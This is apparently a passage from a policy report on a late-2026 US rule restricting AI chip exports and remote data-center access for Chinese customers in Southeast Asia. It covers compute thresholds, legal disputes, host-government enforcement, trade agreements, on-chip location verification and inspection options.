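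The rule also affects chip designers. Foundries and packaging companies must presume that certain advanced chips they make for other companies are restricted AI chips, unless they can show otherwise. BIS has left them fewer ways to show this when the designer is in a country that needs a license for AI chips. A Malaysian start-up that designs its own processor and has it made in Taiwan may therefore face more questions.

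### How much computing power the threshold allows

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 757 of them total 11,984,824 and one more takes the total over the 12,000,000 limit. With eight chips per server, 94 servers stay under the limit and 95 exceed it. It takes fewer of the newer chips to reach it. The H200 and AMD's MI325X both have a TPP below 21,000, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), so at least 572 of either are needed to exceed the limit. The Blackwell figures below are Nvidia's published speeds multiplied by the bit length.

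| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | Just under 21,000 | At least 572 |
| Nvidia B200 | About 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia GB200, in racks of 72 | About 40,000 | 301, or five racks |

The largest rentals reported in the region are all far above the threshold. The Chinese developer whose engineers carried hard drives to Malaysia reportedly rented about 300 servers. If each held eight H100s, their combined TPP was 38 million, about three times the threshold. INF Tech's 2,304 Blackwell chips in Indonesia total about 92 million, nearly eight times the threshold. ByteDance's planned 36,000 B200s would total 108 times the threshold.

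The leading American clusters are bigger still. The first version of xAI's Colossus in Memphis had about 100,000 H100s in 2024, roughly 130 times the threshold, and the largest clusters have grown considerably since. A Chinese company that stays below the threshold therefore cannot train a model that competes with the best current ones.

A customer below the threshold could still train a useful model given enough time, because TPP measures speed and does not limit how long a customer may use the chips. Computing power just below the threshold, running at 40% of its top speed, would perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days. At that rate, it would take a little over a year to reach the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ operations and more than ten years to reach California's 10²⁶.

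DeepSeek has reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s. The H800 is a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips but the same TPP. On 757 of these chips, the same run would take about five months. So a Chinese developer could use chips in Johor to repeat one of China's best training runs of 2024, and no one would need a license under the data center control. The resulting model would be old by late 2026 but good enough for many commercial purposes and probably some military ones.

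The threshold is much stricter than Nvidia's reported cap on Chinese business. A cloud provider with 100,000 H100s could rent 49,000 of them to Chinese customers under Nvidia's 49% limit, but only 757 under the new rule without a license. Morrison Foerster says the threshold applies to the power supplied to "companies" with these headquarters, which suggests that a data center has to add up the power it supplies to all its Chinese customers.

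The threshold is also low compared with those that host governments use. At about 10 kilowatts per server, 95 H100 servers need slightly less than one megawatt. Singapore's new data center licenses start at 3 and 10 megawatts, so a site could be large enough to need American approval for its customers but too small for a Singaporean license.

### Linked sites, changes of use and recommender systems

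According to Morrison Foerster, the limit also applies across "linked data centers", meaning facilities on a shared network that pool their resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. An operator therefore cannot avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's chips between linked sites. For example, two sites in Johor with 500 H100s each would have about 7.9 million TPP apiece. If the operator links them and rents all 1,000 chips to Chinese customers, the total is 15.8 million and the control applies.

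Chinese developers might get around this by using unrelated providers. If a developer rents 700 H100s from each of four companies with separate networks, it has 2,800 chips, but each company stays under the limit. Training one large model across the four sites would be hard because the chips need to exchange data constantly. But the developer could run separate experiments at each site or use the chips to answer users' questions. The providers might not know about one another, and no government in the region collects the records that would connect them.

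The rule also covers changes of use after delivery. Suppose a Malaysian operator imports 2,000 H100s for local banks, loses some of these customers a year later and offers 1,000 of the chips to a developer in Beijing. US regulations treat a change in an item's end use within one country as an in-country transfer, so the operator needs a license before it switches customers. This requirement applies whether or not an operator took part in the original import. BIS would depend on the operator to report the change, since there would be no new shipment to draw attention to it.

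The exception for commercial recommender systems covers the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose which products or videos to show. BIS considers these systems less of a threat to national security. The exception could be valuable to ByteDance, because recommendations are central to TikTok. But if ByteDance used 30,000 of its planned 36,000 B200s for recommendations and 5,900 for other apps, the 5,900 alone would be well over the limit.

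Such a division would be difficult to check. The same chip can rank videos and train a language model on the same day, and the two kinds of system increasingly use similar mathematics. A cloud company that rents out whole machines would have to rely largely on the customer's word or sign a contract that gives it access to the customer's logs.

### The February deadline for existing customers

Data centers that already supplied Chinese customers with more than 12,000,000 TPP have 90 days to get a license if they want to continue. They must have it by February 17, 2027, less than a month after public comments close. New chip shipments have needed licenses since November 19, except for certain shipments already on their way, which have a 30-day grace period.

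Indosat would need a license to keep serving INF Tech if it was already doing so before the rule. The same applies to Aolani if it had already installed enough of the chips it was buying for ByteDance, except to the extent that ByteDance uses them for recommendations.

The penalty for missing the deadline is oddly mild. BIS wrote that such data centers would "face future export restrictions", which seems to mean withholding new chips rather than punishing the continued service. This may be because US export rules apply when someone exports, re-exports or transfers an item, and keeping a server in the same rack for the same customer may not count as any of these. The threat is still serious for a growing cloud company, which needs new chips every year or two, but much less so for an operator that plans to run its current servers until they wear out.

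### Whether earlier rentals were lawful

BIS called the data center control "a logical extension of existing controls", since a license was already required to supply advanced chips for companies with a Chinese parent. Morrison Foerster warned that the rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centers that such companies used remotely.

Lawyers who dispute those assertions have strong precedents. The law firm Wiley reports in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that its regulations did not cover computing capacity provided through grid or cloud services, and that it reaffirmed this in 2014. Wiley concluded that, before November 2026, US export controls did not stop data centers from offering remote access to customers in countries to which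 exporting the chips required a license. Companies that relied on this position for more than a decade could reasonably object if BIS now treated their rentals as violations.

BIS may have a better argument about how the chips reached the data center. The 2009 and 2014 opinions concerned the computing service and did not necessarily cover a shipment of hardware known to be for one Chinese company. Much could depend on what it means to export a chip "for" such a company. If Aolani ordered 36,000 chips only because ByteDance had agreed to rent them, BIS could argue that Aolani was buying them for ByteDance and that the 2023 license requirement applied. Aolani could reply that it owned the chips and that ByteDance was only buying a service. On the public evidence, Aolani's position fits BIS's earlier statements better, but the outcome might depend on the contract.

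The dispute affects more than past fines, because US regulations forbid anyone to finance, use, store or service an item while knowing that someone exported it illegally. If the original shipment was a violation, a bank that lends against the servers or a technician who repairs them could be breaking American law. In June 2026, BIS said that genuine data center operators who otherwise followed the regulations did not have to stop using or servicing their chips "until further notice", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). This would offer little protection to an operator if BIS concluded that the operator had helped a Chinese company avoid the license requirement.

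### Singapore offers to help with checks

Singapore's government responded quickly and without openly criticizing the rule. On November 16, a spokesperson said the country did not condone companies using their association with Singapore to violate other countries' laws (Ang, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, 2026). The trade and digital ministries said the next day that they were studying the details, talking to affected companies and discussing the scope of the controls with American officials (Xinhua, *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls*, 2026).

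Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, said the country was seeking "trusted access" for legitimate businesses (Ng, 2026, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*). Singapore presumably hopes that buyers who accept extra checks will get quick licenses or an exception like the one for American companies.

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, made the most concrete offer. After a summit of Southeast Asian leaders in Manila, he said Singapore could help the United States check how companies use AI chips there (Tham, 2026, *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*). He also promised firm action against companies that used Singapore to get around export controls.

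The offer is consistent with Singapore's position in February 2025 that it has no duty to enforce unilateral American controls. Singapore can let American officers visit a data center without making it a crime to violate those controls. But Wong offered to help check how companies use the chips, which goes beyond confirming that a server is still in its rack. To check use, an inspector would need rental contracts and software logs, and Singapore has not announced whether it would compel companies to provide them.

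Even full cooperation from Singapore would cover only chips in Singapore. Many of the servers that Singapore companies buy go directly to Malaysia or elsewhere. The five-country license depends on where the chips go, so a Singapore company that orders servers for Johor needs American permission to send them to Malaysia. Checking the servers there requires Malaysia's cooperation.

### Malaysia asks who is importing the chips

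Malaysia at first asked Washington to explain the rule. On November 18, Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani said officials were asking the US Embassy and American trade representatives about the licensing terms and data centers that serve third parties. He promised to notify all 117 approved data center projects, some still under construction, once Washington officially communicated the requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026).

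The rule took effect the next day. Under US law, publication in the Federal Register binds companies even if the US government has not written to their governments. Any operator that waited for MITI's notice before reviewing its contracts used up part of its 90 days.

By December 1, the Malaysian government had asked data centers to comply with the US rule and avoid the seven companies that Washington had listed over Megaspeed. The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) calls this a request in one place and an order to operators across the 117 projects in another. "Request" is probably more accurate, at least for the American licensing terms, because no Malaysian law makes it an offense to break them.

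Johari told Parliament the same day that Malaysia could not be expected to enforce the rules without knowing who was importing the chips. He said the government had proposed that the United States "give us a list". CNA reported that Malaysian authorities lacked proper records of chip customers. The minister's tone had changed since November 10, when he said Speedmatrix was not under investigation because there was no "credible evidence" or formal foreign request, according to Teoh.

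A list would help Malaysia enforce both its own export permit and the American rule. Officials could visit each importer, count its servers and ask it to explain any that were missing. Compiling a list should also be easier for the United States from now on, because license applications for new shipments will name the buyers and exporters will report what they deliver to exempt American companies. US law generally keeps license applications confidential, but the commerce secretary can release information from them in the national interest.

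The US government may also have incomplete information about chips already in Malaysia. Most sales of those chips needed no license, so BIS would have to ask Nvidia and the server makers for their records. The records might identify a trading company in Singapore or Kuala Lumpur but not the company that eventually installed the servers.

Johari's complaint is only partly convincing, because importers have to identify themselves to Malaysian customs. AI servers share tariff codes with ordinary computers, but customs could narrow the search by price. The servers it seized at Kuala Lumpur airport in 2026 were worth roughly $180,000 to $400,000 each, while an ordinary office server costs perhaps $10,000. Officials could probably draw up a rough list of large buyers from customs declarations, although it would miss importers who gave false descriptions or values. For future shipments, Malaysia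 could require importers to notify MITI without needing help from Washington.

On December 1, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told Parliament that Malaysia would enforce export laws to protect its semiconductor trade with the United States, worth 233 billion ringgit (about $57 billion). He said it would not accept conditions that kept China or other countries from investing and producing chips in Malaysia. The American rule does not forbid such investment, but it makes Malaysian AI data centers much less useful to Chinese companies. If investors leave, Anwar may find it hard to maintain the distinction between enforcing export laws and restricting investment.

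### What the rule means for Thailand, Indonesia and China

In Thailand, the main change is that BIS will see license applications for new chips before the chips arrive. An order in a Thai company's name, like those in the Georgia case, would require an application, and BIS could have the buyer checked before approving it. Local cloud companies such as Siam AI will also have to wait for licenses, while an American competitor in Bangkok can use the exception.

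Indonesia faces the same requirement, and Indosat must decide immediately what to do about INF Tech. BIS might grant a license, because it will review applications case by case and INF Tech's founder is an American citizen. But the rule depends on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, so the founder's citizenship does not exempt INF Tech. If Indosat ends the contract to protect its supply of chips, it will have to find other customers for about $100 million of hardware.

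Companies that comply may also risk retaliation from China. China's 2021 Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law provides for countermeasures against people and organizations that help carry out foreign measures it considers discriminatory. In May 2025, the Chinese commerce ministry warned that anyone who implemented American guidance against Huawei's AI chips might be breaking Chinese law. If China took the same view of the November rule, a Malaysian cloud company that cut off a Chinese developer could face a lawsuit or lose business in China. A company with no assets or customers there would face less risk.

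### Lenders and listed companies

In the week of November 10, after the news about Jensen Huang and Megaspeed, YTL Power lost an eighth of its market value, or 5.5 billion ringgit (about $1.4 billion), Teoh reported on November 13. YTL Power is the parent of YTL's data center business, and investors were trying to work out how much of its capacity Megaspeed rented. The United States had not yet published the licensing terms, so the fall does not measure the market's reaction to them.

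Bankers told Teoh that about half of the financing deals for upcoming Malaysian data centers had stalled. They expected delays of up to six months while lenders waited for clarity from Washington. One investment banker said that demand still exceeded supply, but "if the GPUs can't come in, you can't even offer any compute". The banker added that no lender would finance a company under American investigation. The bankers were unnamed and involved in the deals, so the figure of one half is a rough impression.

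Malaysia has a lot at stake. Data center projects approved there in the first half of 2026 were worth 95.8 billion ringgit (about $24 billion), nearly 44% of all approved investment in the country, compared with 1.25 billion ringgit, or 0.4%, in 2021. According to Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, the rule could "snuff out" the region's data center boom.

That outcome seems too pessimistic for projects with American tenants, which now have a clear way to get chips. It is more plausible for projects that depend on Chinese customers, who are thought to use about half of Malaysia's capacity. A lender considering such a project has to ask whether BIS will grant a license, how long that will take and what the building would be worth without its main tenant. Data centers that mostly store files or run online shops face less risk because they need fewer AI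 chips.

### Who has to do the checking

BIS requires chip exporters, foreign foundries and data centers to investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners, and gives host governments no comparable task. This moves the burden of due diligence to companies. Because these companies need future chips, the rule gives them a stronger reason to comply than most host governments can.

Governments nevertheless face consequences if companies in their territory evade the rule. BIS will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, further chip licensing or a lower status in the US export control system. It can also put the companies involved on the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them. The rule's summary does not define tolerating evasion. A government that blocked an inspection after receiving clear evidence of evasion would presumably qualify.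 It is less clear whether Malaysia would if it failed to collect records of data center customers, which it never promised to do.

Import restrictions are probably the most worrying threat for Malaysia, whose semiconductor trade with the United States is worth far more than its trade in AI servers. But the United States would find it hard to impose such severe restrictions over a few hundred smuggled chips, and companies uninvolved in the smuggling would bear much of the cost. Blacklisting an individual company is a more credible response.

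Washington still needs host governments to check whether companies are telling the truth. Suppose a Johor operator promises BIS that no Chinese customer will use its 2,000 H100s, then rents them to a developer in Beijing through a Malaysian shell company. The operator's reports would look correct. A tip or an unusual payment might make BIS suspicious, but only Malaysian officials could force their way into the building or seize the operator's records.

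The rule may make prosecution easier in Singapore, because suppliers will now ask buyers more questions. Until now, a buyer could often avoid liability under section 424B by truthfully telling Dell that it would lease the servers out. Dell now has good reason to ask which companies will use the servers, who owns those companies and how much computing power each will get. A buyer who knowingly gives a false answer could face a fraud charge, even if the servers never leave the data center.

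## What host governments are able and willing to enforce

Malaysia may lose an investor if its officials find hidden Chinese customers in a Johor data center, but if they do not look, it may lose access to American chips or face higher tariffs. Thailand and Indonesia face the same choice, with different amounts at stake.

### What each country stands to lose

Data centers made up 43.9% of the 218.5 billion ringgit of investment that Malaysia approved in the first half of 2026, according to MIDA's *Approved Private Investments in Various Economic Sectors, January-June 2026* (2026). A year earlier the share was about 26%, based on figures in Reuters' *From scale to purpose*, a sponsored article. Data centers and cloud computing took 34.6 billion ringgit in the first quarter of 2026, according to The Star's *Malaysia secures RM92.8bil approved investments in 1Q 2026* (2026). That was 37% of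 the quarter's total, so their share must have risen to nearly half in the second quarter.

These figures overstate what Malaysia would lose if the investors left. An approval is only a plan, and much of the money spent on an AI data center goes to foreign companies for imported servers. Data centers also employ few people once they are built. MIDA expects the manufacturing projects approved in the same half-year to create more than five times as many jobs per ringgit as the service projects, which include data centers. But the industry is already large enough to affect growth. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, cites central bank figures showing that services grew 5.9% in the second quarter of 2026, partly because of demand for data centers.

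Malaysia exported goods worth 198.65 billion ringgit to the United States in 2024, more than to any other country, according to MITI's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Malaysia–USA’s Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2025). Semiconductors made up 56.2 billion ringgit of that. China buys slightly less from Malaysia but is its largest trading partner once imports are included.

| | Data centers | Exports to the United States | Exports to China |
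|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | 43.9% of approved investment, first half of 2026 | 199 billion ringgit in 2024 | Slightly less |
| Thailand | About half the value of applications for investment incentives, first half of 2025 | About $55 billion in 2024 | About $35 billion in 2024 |
| Indonesia | Not shown separately in headline investment figures | $31 billion in 2025 | Roughly twice as much |

Thailand's figure isn't directly comparable with Malaysia's because it counts applications, many of which may never become projects. Indonesia has the least to lose from a chip shortage, because metals and mining attract much more of its foreign investment than computing does. Antara News' *Indonesia eyes stronger US trade ties through reciprocal trade deal* (2026) put realized American investment in Indonesia at only $1.72 billion for the first half of 2026. The American market still matters to Indonesia,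 which had a trade surplus of $8.56 billion with the United States in the same period.

All three countries need American chips for their data centers, since Chinese companies cannot yet supply enough good alternatives. Using Chinese chips is also a sensitive subject. In May 2025, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI project using 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips, and her office withdrew the remarks a day later.

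These incentives affect smuggling and rentals differently. A server that passes through a Malaysian warehouse on its way to Shanghai earns the country almost nothing. It uses no local electricity and employs nobody for long, and the profit goes to middlemen. A host government loses little by stopping such shipments, and doing so pleases Washington. A Chinese developer that rents 2,000 chips in Johor for three years pays for electricity, land and staff, and helps a local company repay its loans. A government acting purely out of self-interest would therefore pursue smugglers and leave tenants alone, which is roughly what Malaysia did until November 2026.

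### Export controls in the US trade agreements

The United States tried to change these incentives through trade agreements. President Trump and Prime Minister Anwar signed the *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* in Kuala Lumpur on October 26, 2025 (American Presidency Project, 2025). In Article 5.2, Malaysia promises to "align with all unilateral export controls in force by the United States" and to ensure that its companies do not "backfill or undermine" them, for instance by selling China what American companies may not. Malaysia would also cooperate with a view to restricting its nationals' dealings with companies on the Entity List. In return, the United States "may" consider Malaysia's cooperation when it administers its own export controls, but it is not required to.

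A duty to align with American controls contradicts MITI's position, repeated in November 2026, that Malaysia does not enforce unilateral controls. When the agreement drew criticism at home, MITI told the public that Article 5.2 "merely" provided for cooperation and that any implementation would be subject to Malaysian law. The second point is correct, because Malaysia would act "through its domestic regulatory process". But that phrase concerns how Malaysia aligns its rules, and it is hard to read it as letting Malaysia choose not to align them. The obvious way to comply would be to add AI chips to the Strategic Items List, which Malaysia had not done as of mid-2026.

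The agreement has no court or arbitration panel. If either side thinks the other has broken a promise, it may review the terms and act under its own law, after consultations "when practicable". Another clause lets each side impose extra tariffs to protect its national security, so Malaysia could comply fully and still face new tariffs.

None of this appears to be in force. The agreement takes effect 60 days after the two governments notify each other that they have completed their legal procedures, unless they agree on another date. Griffith University's *Malaysia and the United States* reports that Malaysia never ratified it and that Tengku Zafrul, the minister who negotiated it, admitted before leaving office that it was lopsided. Malaysia had made its promises in exchange for relief from Trump's tariffs, but on February 20, 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency powers law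 he had used did not authorize those tariffs. The Star's *ART is ‘null and void’, Johari confirms after Supreme Court ruling* (2026) reported that Zafrul's successor, Johari Abdul Ghani, then declared the agreement "null and void".

But Malaysia did not formally withdraw. An American official said the United States had received no notice, according to The Diplomat's *Malaysia Has Not Informed US of Withdrawal From Trade Deal* (2026). RANE's *Kuala Lumpur Declares Trade Deal Null and Void* (2026) found that neither government had produced a written termination.

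Eight months later, Johari relied on the agreement he had declared void. On November 25, 2026, the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) proposed tariffs on 14 trading partners, including Malaysia and Singapore, according to AsiaOne's *Trump proposes new tariffs on 14 partners including Singapore, Malaysia and China* (2026). USTR (2026) based them on a finding that excess manufacturing capacity there burdens American commerce. The proposed rate for Malaysia is up to 18%, but it could reach 25% if the United States is dissatisfied with the current talks and Malaysia's commitments under the agreement. Johari answered that the United States had promised a maximum of 19%, according to Malaysiakini's *'You promised us 19pct'* (2026). The final rate is due in the first quarter of 2027.

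The United States can therefore penalize Malaysia for breaking promises that do not legally bind it. The difference between an 18% and a 25% tariff would come to about 14 billion ringgit a year if it applied to everything Malaysia sold to the United States in 2024. The cost to Malaysia would be lower, because some goods would probably be exempt and American importers would pay part of it. The agreement also covers cars, halal meat and digital taxes, among other subjects, so Malaysia might avoid the higher rate by making concessions on those and doing nothing more about chips.

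Indonesia's agreement followed in February 2026. The two countries will cooperate to "ensure adequate export controls and investment security", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Indonesia also promised to help restrict dealings with companies on the Entity List and US sanctions lists, within Indonesian law, according to Laksonomics, a site that explains the agreement article by article. Another promise, to develop a modern export control system, would matter more than the others because Indonesian police currently have to rely on customs offenses. The agreement takes effect 90 days after both sides exchange notifications (Ringel and Crosswy, *U.S. Signs Trade Deals with Taiwan and Indonesia*, 2026). Antara News still called it "proposed" in October 2026. Either side can leave on 30 days' notice.

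Thailand and Vietnam had only framework agreements with the United States in October 2025, according to *U.S. Announces Trade Agreements with Four Southeast Asian Countries*, by the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Thompson Hine, another trade-law firm, reported that Thailand and the United States have since reached "substantial conclusion" in their negotiations. Singapore has had a free trade agreement with the United States since 2004, long before the chip controls.

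### Staff, skills and access

Malaysia and Indonesia each have more than 10,000 customs staff, but most of their work is collecting duties and taxes. Neither government is known to have published how many of its officers can identify an AI server. In 2025, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia, according to the Center for a New American Security. BIS carried out roughly 1,500 end-use checks worldwide in fiscal year 2023, on everything from aircraft parts to laboratory equipment. It is not known to have published how many of its checks have involved AI servers in Malaysia, Thailand or Indonesia.

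If a host government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS can start adding the company to its Unverified List, which makes American suppliers take extra precautions. After another 60 days, it can move the company to the Entity List. This is a strong threat against a company that wants more chips, but a smuggler who has already sold the chips can use the four months to close the business.

Checking whether servers are still in place takes fewer people than these numbers suggest, because inspectors can test a random sample. Suppose an operator has diverted 10% of its servers and replaced them with dummies. If an inspector tests 29 servers at random, the chance that all of them are genuine is 0.9²⁹, or just under 5%, so the inspector will catch the operator about 95% of the time. If only 2% have been diverted, the inspector has to test 149 servers for the same chance of catching the operator.

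At 15 minutes per server, a team could check 29 servers in about a day. Checking that many at each site, one team could visit all 117 of Malaysia's approved data center projects in less than six months, even if all were already running. The team would have to switch on the machines to rule out dummies, and arrive with little warning so that an operator could not borrow servers from another site.

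The main obstacle is that the team would not know which servers should be there. Checking a sample can show that the racks match the operator's list, but an operator that has sold 600 of its 1,000 servers can hand over a list of the remaining 400. Malaysia could fix this by requiring importers to report serial numbers when servers arrive. This would need a new rule and some software but few extra staff, so the lack of an import record probably reflects Malaysia's priorities more than its capacity.

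Limited staff and expertise are a more serious problem when officials want to know who is using the chips or what models those users are training. Tracing a customer's owners through several countries can take an experienced investigator weeks. Reading the logs of a training run requires engineers who can earn far more at cloud companies than at customs services.

### Whether hosts act only under pressure

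In January 2025, two leaders of the US House committee on China, Republican John Moolenaar and Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi, asked the White House to consider strict chip licensing for countries such as Singapore unless they were willing to crack down on shipments to China. The request implied that these governments could do more but would not without a threat. A harsher version is that host governments tolerate evasion because they profit from it.

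The timing of Malaysia's actions supports the first claim. The police investigation, the permit requirement and the request for a list of chip importers each came soon after American allegations or news of American restrictions. Malaysia followed the same pattern outside the chip trade. In May 2025, a month after Trump announced his tariffs, MITI took over from business associations in issuing certificates of origin for goods going to the United States.

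But Washington applied pressure almost continuously in these two years, so nearly any action by a host government came soon after a threat. Singapore's police raided the Aperia group about a month after Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi's letter, but ministers said the case began with an anonymous tip. Malaysian customs officers made their two large airport seizures before the new rule and without any publicly known ultimatum. Pressure also does not always work, since the Supermicro indictment has led to no publicly known Thai investigation.

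No host government is known to have acted on its own initiative against a large paying customer of a data center. Malaysia's investment authority advised operators to drop Megaspeed's companies only after the United States had put them on the Entity List. Hosts seem willing to pursue smugglers with little prompting but reluctant to act against data center customers, which is consistent with their economic incentives.

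The evidence that hosts profit from evasion is weaker. They do profit from Chinese customers renting computing power, but most of those rentals complied with US rules until November 2026, so they were not evasion. No public evidence shows that any government in the region took a share of smuggling profits or protected a smuggler.

Officials in the region say they have no duty to enforce another state's unilateral law, as Singapore's ministers told Parliament in 2025. They are right about international law, which leaves each state to decide what is a crime on its territory unless it has agreed otherwise. The European Union goes further and has since 1996 forbidden its companies to comply with certain American sanctions on third countries. Malaysia's position is more awkward because its prime minister signed a promise to align with American controls, and its trade minister still wants the tariff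 rate that came with it. The lack of a legal duty does not help Washington predict what a government will do, since Singapore denies having one and has still brought more charges over AI servers than any of its neighbors.

The region also complains that Washington withholds the information host governments need. This complaint is most convincing from Singapore, which says it spent more than a year asking for help with Supermicro's records. The United States has also not fully explained why it considers these countries risky. Its November rule gives no country-by-country evidence of diversion, as Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) noted.

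Malaysia's version is less convincing because Malaysia could collect much of the information itself. Anwar said on November 13, 2026, that neither Singapore nor the United States had made a formal request about Megaspeed, Teoh reported. But in March 2025, Singapore's home affairs minister said he had asked Malaysia for information about servers sent there. Both statements may be true if Singapore's request was informal or did not name Megaspeed. If so, the lack of a formal request is weak evidence of what Malaysia knew.

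### Location checks built into chips

If host governments are reluctant to look for missing chips, the chips' locations could be checked remotely. The most developed method measures how long a chip takes to reply to a message. A trusted server in a known place, such as Singapore, sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends back. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If the round trip takes two milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 300 kilometers from the server. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometers from Singapore, so a reply from a chip there would take at least 25 milliseconds.

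A smuggler cannot beat this test with a relay in Johor, because the random number would still have to travel to the chip in Shanghai to be signed. Dummy servers with genuine labels would also fail, because they don't contain the key. The smuggler would have to copy the key out of the chip, which good hardware makes difficult. A slow reply is harder to interpret, because a busy network can delay the reply from a chip that never left Johor. The smuggler can also disconnect the chip, since training does not require an internet connection. BIS would then know that the chip had stopped responding, but someone would still have to go and look for it.

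*The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), by a former analyst at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, supports such checks and notes that developers have demonstrated them on Nvidia's H100. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it was developing software to help data centers locate their own chips, but the software is optional, so it is of little use against an owner who wants to hide them.

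The Chip Security Act would require location checks. Representative Bill Huizenga and Senator Tom Cotton, both Republicans, introduced it in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on March 26, 2026, a week after the Supermicro indictment became public. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote, but FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* page lists a count of 42 to 0, so the committee probably held a recorded vote later that day. In July 2026, senators planned to include the bill in the annual defense bill, according to the Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). It is not known to have become law by early December.

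One version of the bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to impose the requirement, according to Legis1, a site that tracks legislation. An amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2025) allowed a year. Under the amendment, a chip would need a way to verify its location before anyone exported it, re-exported it or transferred it within a foreign country. Chips already running in Malaysia would therefore escape the requirement until someone transferred them to a new owner, unless Nvidia could add the feature through an update and the operator installed it.

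Supporters see the checks as a way to compensate for the shortage of inspectors. Moolenaar argued in a statement on Capitol Releases that they would make American chips harder to steal. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, says BIS could concentrate its limited staff on suspicious cases and approve more exports elsewhere. That is plausible, since one officer who cannot visit every data center in Southeast Asia might still be able to visit the few whose chips have stopped responding to the checks.

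The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that hackers could exploit the added features to attack the systems that use the chips. Any new code in a chip's control software carries some risk, but signing a random number is a small task and much less dangerous than a remote off switch, which the location test does not need. Trust is a more practical worry. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over possible tracking features in its H20 chip, and Malaysian operators may also dislike equipment that reports to a foreign government.

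Even a perfect location check would not have detected most Chinese use of chips in Malaysia. All of ByteDance's planned 36,000 chips could pass the check from Johor while ByteDance trained a model on them.

### Suppliers and informants

Suppliers can ask about customers as well as locations, and the November 2026 rule gives them strong reasons to do so. The amendment to the Chip Security Act would require license holders to notify the government if, for example, they learned that a chip was not at its declared location. Before November 2026, this requirement would have had little effect in Malaysia because most sales there needed no license. It would now cover most new shipments there, except those under the exemption for American companies.

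A supplier has leverage over a buyer that a government may lack, but the supplier relies on what the buyer tells it. The supplier's own staff may also be part of a scheme to evade the restrictions, as prosecutors allege in the Supermicro case, where an internal audit interrupted the shipments only briefly.

Informants could fill some of these gaps. In May 2026 the US Senate passed a bill to reward and protect people who report export control violations to BIS, according to Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. The bill still needed House approval. The Aperia case shows how useful one tip can be, and an engineer at a cloud company may know things that aren't in any shipping document, such as which Beijing laboratory sends in the training jobs. But an American statute would give an engineer in Johor little protection against dismissal or a lawsuit for breach of confidence.

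### Inspection rights and the Gulf chip deals

The United States could also ask for access in advance. In November 2025, the Commerce Department allowed two state-backed companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips if they met security and reporting requirements. Washington could insist on these terms because it had required licenses for exports of advanced chips to both countries since 2023.

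Since November 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has been able to set conditions on licenses to export AI chips to Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. It can make a license for a data center in Johor, Malaysia, conditional on unannounced visits, serial-number records and customer lists. The operator would agree to these conditions before it received the chips, and BIS could refuse it more chips if it broke the agreement. American officers would still need the Malaysian government's permission to visit.

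The Gulf model will be harder to apply in Malaysia. Washington negotiated with two Gulf governments that largely control the buyers, but in Malaysia it would deal with dozens of private operators, some of which serve mainly Chinese customers. The reaction to the 2025 trade agreement also suggests that Malaysian voters would resent a treaty giving American inspectors access to local companies. They would more easily accept joint visits led by Malaysian officials, who could use their own search powers if an operator refused entry. Singapore's offer to help the United States check how companies use AI chips is a step toward this kind of cooperation.

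| Method | Where is the chip? | Who uses it? | What is it training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location check in the chip | Yes, while the chip is connected | No | No |
| Duties on suppliers | Only the declared address, unless someone visits | Often, if the buyer tells the truth | Rarely |
| Rewards for informants | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Agreed inspections | Yes, at the time of the visit | Yes, if inspectors can see contracts and payments | Only if inspectors can see logs and test the model |

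Only inspections could routinely establish where the chips are, who is using them and what they are being used to train, but inspections also depend on the host government more than other methods do. They would have to go further than the Gulf terms made public so far, which cover security, diversion and reporting but do not include a right to test the models that customers train. Under the same terms, an inspector in Johor could confirm that 2,000 chips were in their racks and that the customer was not Chinese, but could not find out what the customer was training.
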